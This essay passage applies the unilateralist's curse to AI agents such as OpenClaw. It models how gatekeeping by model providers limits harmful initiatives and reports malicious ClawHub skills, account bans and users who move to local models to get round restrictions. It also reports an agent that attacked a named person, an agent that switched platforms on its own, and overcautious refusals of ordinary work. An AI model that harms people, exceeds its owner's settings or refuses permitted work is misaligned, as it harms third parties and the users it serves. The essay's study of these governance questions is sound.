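Limits of this kind do not help when the harm comes from what an act releases. A weapon's design fits in one message, and no one can make its readers forget it. *The Progressive* could not have recalled the hydrogen bomb's mechanism after publishing it. Living things can be equally hard to recall. Bostrom and colleagues cite gene drives, which pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half. A gene drive could make mosquitoes incapable of spreading malaria, but it could also spread through a wild population with unforeseen effects. Instructions for making one would be as hard to withdraw as the organism itself.

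Safeguards may also make people bolder. If an undo button removes nine-tenths of the harm from each mistake, but people then make ten times as many mistakes, the total harm is unchanged. This boldness may partly explain the freedom that experienced Claude Code users give their agents, since programmers can usually undo a bad change.

### Several measures at once

No single measure is enough to prevent a harm that one person can cause, because each leaves too many people willing to act. Together they could come close. Suppose a cautious default raises the thresholds of a million naive actors by 0.68, warnings make their estimates a tenth more accurate, and a one-day delay makes them decide twice, with half of their error changing overnight as before. The expected number who launch an initiative of value −3 falls from 1,350 to about 0.3, and the chance that anyone does falls from near certainty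 to about 25 per cent.

That result holds only if all three measures apply to every one of the million people. If one person in 100 runs a modified program without them, the expected number of launches among those 10,000 people is 13 or 14, and at least one launch is almost certain.

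## Handing the decision to a smaller body

Owners who run a modified agent avoid the program's defaults and warnings, but most of them still need something someone else controls, such as a company's AI model. A rule applied there binds people who would never have agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues include the general idea, deferring to existing institutions such as laws or customs, among their norms of moral deference.

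### Knowing the rule instead of the people

Laws often restrain lone actors by requiring a democratic decision, or by giving one person or body authority over a subject. In many countries, for example, a patient who is sure an antibiotic would help still needs a doctor's prescription to buy one.

Deferring to institutions is the only remedy in the 2016 article that already governs whole populations. A person who obeys a law has to know the rule, but not how many other people face the same choice, who they are or what they think. Bostrom and colleagues say that this remedy lifts the curse only where a high degree of communication and coordination is possible. That seems to exclude a crowd of strangers, but legislators and officials can do the communicating when they make the rule, so the people who follow it later don't have to. The norm may also win acceptance fairly easily, since it reinforces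 arrangements many people already support.

Obedience alone has the same weakness as any conformity norm, because the few who disobey can still act. An institution does better if nobody can act without its permission. Some scientific journals came close to this. After two studies that some people thought could help in developing bioweapons, they agreed to screen papers, and a journal could reject a paper even if its author did not accept the policy or know about it. Such journals are gatekeepers, bodies that many people must go through to act.

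### Where institutions already contain the curse

In his 2016 reply, Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that it matters everywhere, because institutions adapt to past problems and, as a result, often limit dangers that nobody designed them to handle. He connects this with the political thinker Edmund Burke's view that traditions hold a collective wisdom, though he thinks one can observe the adaptation without sharing Burke's philosophy.

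Armstrong's main example is a researcher whose computer search for drugs finds a promising molecule against malaria but also flags possible side effects. Many other teams are running similar searches, so the curse seems to be a reason for caution. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of drug development exist largely to find such dangers. Similarly, he argues that most business ideas the majority thinks worthless probably are, but society benefits when entrepreneurs try them.

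The argument depends on someone later in the process being able to say no. Armstrong accepts that this condition often fails for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies.

A tail risk is a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to learn from, and they leave so little data that people have to rely on models, which can give very different answers. Wider disagreement makes the curse worse. If the typical error doubles, the chance that five naive actors launch an initiative of value −3 rises from 0.7 to 29 per cent. Armstrong's example is the research that made flu viruses more dangerous. The scientists defended it by citing the usual safety reviews, some done by colleagues with similar priorities, but he sees no reason to think those reviews suited a tail risk.

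His example of an under-regulated area is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to catch pollution. Nobody else was in place to correct the designer's mistakes, so the designer should have taken much more care. New technologies raise the same problem because governments seldom regulate them in advance.

In 2016 Armstrong wrote that future AI, unlike the AI of the time, would belong to all three categories at once. AI agents in late 2026 certainly count as new. OpenClaw had been available for about three months when, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026), it passed 219,000 GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects they like. Armstrong expected governments to have the most trouble with popular products from very large companies and less with those from smaller firms. OpenClaw does not fit this pattern,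 because it began as one developer's project, and a government that banned it would still have to deal with every copy on a private computer.

Laws against fraud, hacking and defamation already cover much of the harm an AI agent might do, but a court needs a defendant, and nobody has publicly named the operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. The best-documented restrictions on OpenClaw's users in early 2026 came from companies' terms of service.

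Most uses of agents do not involve a tail risk. People lose emails or passwords often enough for companies to notice and respond. A few uses do involve one, such as giving an agent access to information that would be dangerous if made public, where the first serious mistake might also be irreversible. Armstrong's argument therefore gives some reassurance about common harms but very little about rare ones.

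### From many deciders to a few

One institution adapted quickly to a common harm. OpenClaw's users can extend their agents with add-ons called skills, downloaded from a marketplace named ClawHub. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that an audit by the company Koi Security found 341 of 2,857 skills to be malicious. According to The Decoder, a single account had published more than 300 harmful skills.

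The marketplace's owner was not yet acting as a gatekeeper. A researcher who reported many of the skills told the project about them several times. He says that Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that he had too much to do (Infosecurity Magazine, *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, 2026). A body that decides for everyone needs enough staff or software to make the decisions.

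Later in February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, would scan every skill. ClawHub now approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. Opening more accounts could help a publisher swing a vote, but it doesn't help a skill pass this check, because the check examines the skill and not the publisher.

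OpenClaw called the scans "not a silver bullet". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw then deleted them and banned their publishers' accounts. The episode shows how one check can replace the separate judgements of everyone who might install a skill, though it is not an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the publishers mostly wanted money.

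Companies that sell access to AI models acted on a larger scale. In February 2026 Google cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its platform for writing software with AI. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that a surge in "malicious usage" had degraded the service for other customers. He acknowledged that some of the people cut off had not known they were breaking the terms. One paying customer wrote in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that OpenClaw had switched to Antigravity by itself. The block stopped even people who did not know about the rule, which an appeal to conscience could not have done.

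Anthropic took a milder step in early April. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes the company's email telling subscribers that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw. Subscribers could still connect it to Anthropic's models if they paid separately. VentureBeat reported that in May Anthropic let subscribers use OpenClaw under their plans again, but only up to a fixed monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan.

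Google and Anthropic both showed that a provider can change what many strangers can do without asking them. Google presented its action as a matter of access and capacity, and Anthropic said its subscriptions were not built for such heavy use. Neither was judging whether an agent's plans were harmful. To replace users' judgement, a provider would have to see what an agent was about to do and decide whether to allow it, but providers see only part of an agent's work. An owner turned away by Google or Anthropic could also move the same agent to another company.

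### How complete a gate has to be

If gatekeepers refuse a harmful initiative, only people outside their control can still carry it out. Suppose the gatekeepers control 99.99 per cent of a million naive users, which leaves 100 outside their control. Each of the 100 has a 0.135 per cent chance of favouring an initiative of value −3, so the chance that at least one of them carries it out is 1 − 0.99865^100, or about 13 per cent.

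| Share of a million users covered | People left outside | Chance that value −1 goes ahead | Value −2 | Value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10,000 | practically 100 per cent | practically 100 per cent | practically 100 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 | practically 100 per cent | practically 100 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 100 | practically 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 13 per cent |
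| 99.999 per cent | 10 | 82 per cent | 21 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

A gate that covers all but 100 people makes very harmful initiatives unlikely but does almost nothing about mildly harmful ones.

A campaign that persuaded the same share of people would have the same effect, but it would have to win over each optimist, while a gate stops optimists along with everyone else. Coverage of 99.99 per cent is therefore conceivable for a gate but hardly for a campaign. For harms that add up, even 99 per cent coverage would be nearly enough.

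The table assumes that the people outside are typical, which is probably too optimistic. Someone with a plan that gatekeepers would refuse has more reason than others to find a way round them. If people who favour the initiative of value −3 are ten times as likely as everyone else to be outside, the chance that it goes ahead rises from 13 to about 74 per cent.

The most important way around the gate is to run a model on one's own machine. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told the press that cautious safeguards on commercial tools were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and other models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, he used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. Local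 models require suitable hardware and technical skill, which keeps most people behind the gate. But if one user in 100 managed it, 10,000 would be outside the gate, and it would give no protection against any initiative in the table.

Strictness can therefore reduce coverage. Each refusal that users find unreasonable gives them a reason to leave, as it gave Brown. If an overcautious rule drove 900 more people in the million to local models, the number outside would rise from 100 to 1,000, and the chance that at least one of them would undertake an initiative of value −3 would rise from 13 to 74 per cent. A gatekeeper may have to allow many doubtful acts to prevent the worst ones.

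### The curse among gatekeepers

If one model provider refuses an agent's owner, the owner can try another, as a patient can with doctors. If any one of five providers can enable an initiative, and each judges it independently and about as well as a typical person, the providers are themselves in a unilateralist situation. An initiative of value −1 would still go ahead more often than not, because it needs only one provider's approval, though five deciders are far safer than a million.

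Five companies are also few and identifiable, so they could share what they know about a type of request and act on their joint estimate. A sample of users could deliberate and advise the companies, and the advice would then affect people who had never heard of the group.

Whether the companies are like-minded is much more doubtful. When Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw in April, Steinberger pointed out that OpenAI, which had hired him, and Chinese providers still supported it (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026)). In May, some of Anthropic's critics said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's software agent, while OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)). A permissive provider gains by acting because it wins the customers that a strict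 one turns away, unlike the members of the group in the model. Five competing companies could therefore do worse than five well-meaning people with the same information.

Axios expects every provider to abandon unlimited use eventually, because they all face the same computing costs. This is a reason to expect similar rules about heavy use, which costs providers money, but not about harm to strangers, which often doesn't. With rules about harm, each company has the same reason to wait for its rivals that AI developers have when someone proposes a pause. An agreement among the companies might also need government approval, since competition law often restricts deals between rivals to refuse the same customers.

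Requiring consent from several gatekeepers creates the opposite problem. An agent that sells something may need a model provider, a web host and a payment firm, and any one of them can stop it. If an initiative of value +1 needs the consent of five independent bodies, all five agree only 42 per cent of the time, because the most pessimistic body decides. The number of gatekeepers therefore matters less than whether a user needs the consent of one or all of them.

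A government could settle disputes between companies by law, but the same problem then arises between nations. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no relevant international law exists, deference to national laws only creates a new unilateralist situation, in which the nation with the most favorable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it. The United Nations has 193 member states. If each judged independently and any of them could enable an initiative, one of value −2.7 would go ahead half the time. That is much better than the figure of −4.83 for a million people, but worse than −1.13 for five.

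Armstrong expects negotiations to restrain a lone city, which seems plausible for a geoengineering project that needs aircraft and continues for years. Software is harder to restrain in this respect, because a permissive country need only leave a provider alone for agents using that provider's model to contact people anywhere. Other countries would still know which government to press, whereas they would not know whom to press if the owner were anonymous.

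### When the smaller body is wrong

A single body will reject some good initiatives that someone in a larger group would have carried out. If everyone needs that body's approval, nobody outside it can make up for the mistake.

A dispute in late 2026 shows how widely one decision can apply. Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions Claude Code gives its model Opus 5.5, telling it not to recreate a specific existing video game. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* reports that the company delivered the change remotely and that users found no setting to turn it off. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reports that Addy Osmani, who works at Anthropic, confirmed the change on 30 October and said it was meant to prevent intellectual property infringement.

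A developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for individual clients complained that the tool had begun to refuse work it had done for months. The developer also admitted that the games' publishers had not authorised the work, so the rule may have been working as intended. OpenAI's restrictions were more clearly a mistake. After users complained of blocks and at least one reported ban for examining how devices work, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni described the restrictions as largely accidental and said the company was fixing them.

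One body can at least correct a mistake for everybody at once. After the complaints about Antigravity, a reply on Google's forum announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". Some users had been without access for about two weeks. If thousands of separate people had made the original mistake, each would have had to reverse it.

A mistake is easier to correct than a misuse of power, because whoever misuses power may not want to stop. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own products and then shutting out the open-source alternative. He works for a competitor, and Anthropic cited a lack of capacity, but outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. In October 2026 some users said that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they proved their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their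 accounts were banned after verification* (2026). If they are right, a company can identify people whom other users never could, and can exclude them for reasons unrelated to what their agents did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to institutions may sometimes mean deferring to biased ones.

Narrow rules limit both dangers. The journals agreed to screen only papers that seemed especially open to misuse, so most authors had no reason to avoid those journals, and editors gained little new power over ordinary research. A model provider could similarly block a short list of irreversible acts and leave everything else to its customers. The provider would still have to recognise those acts when an agent attempted them, and its rivals would have to adopt much the same list.
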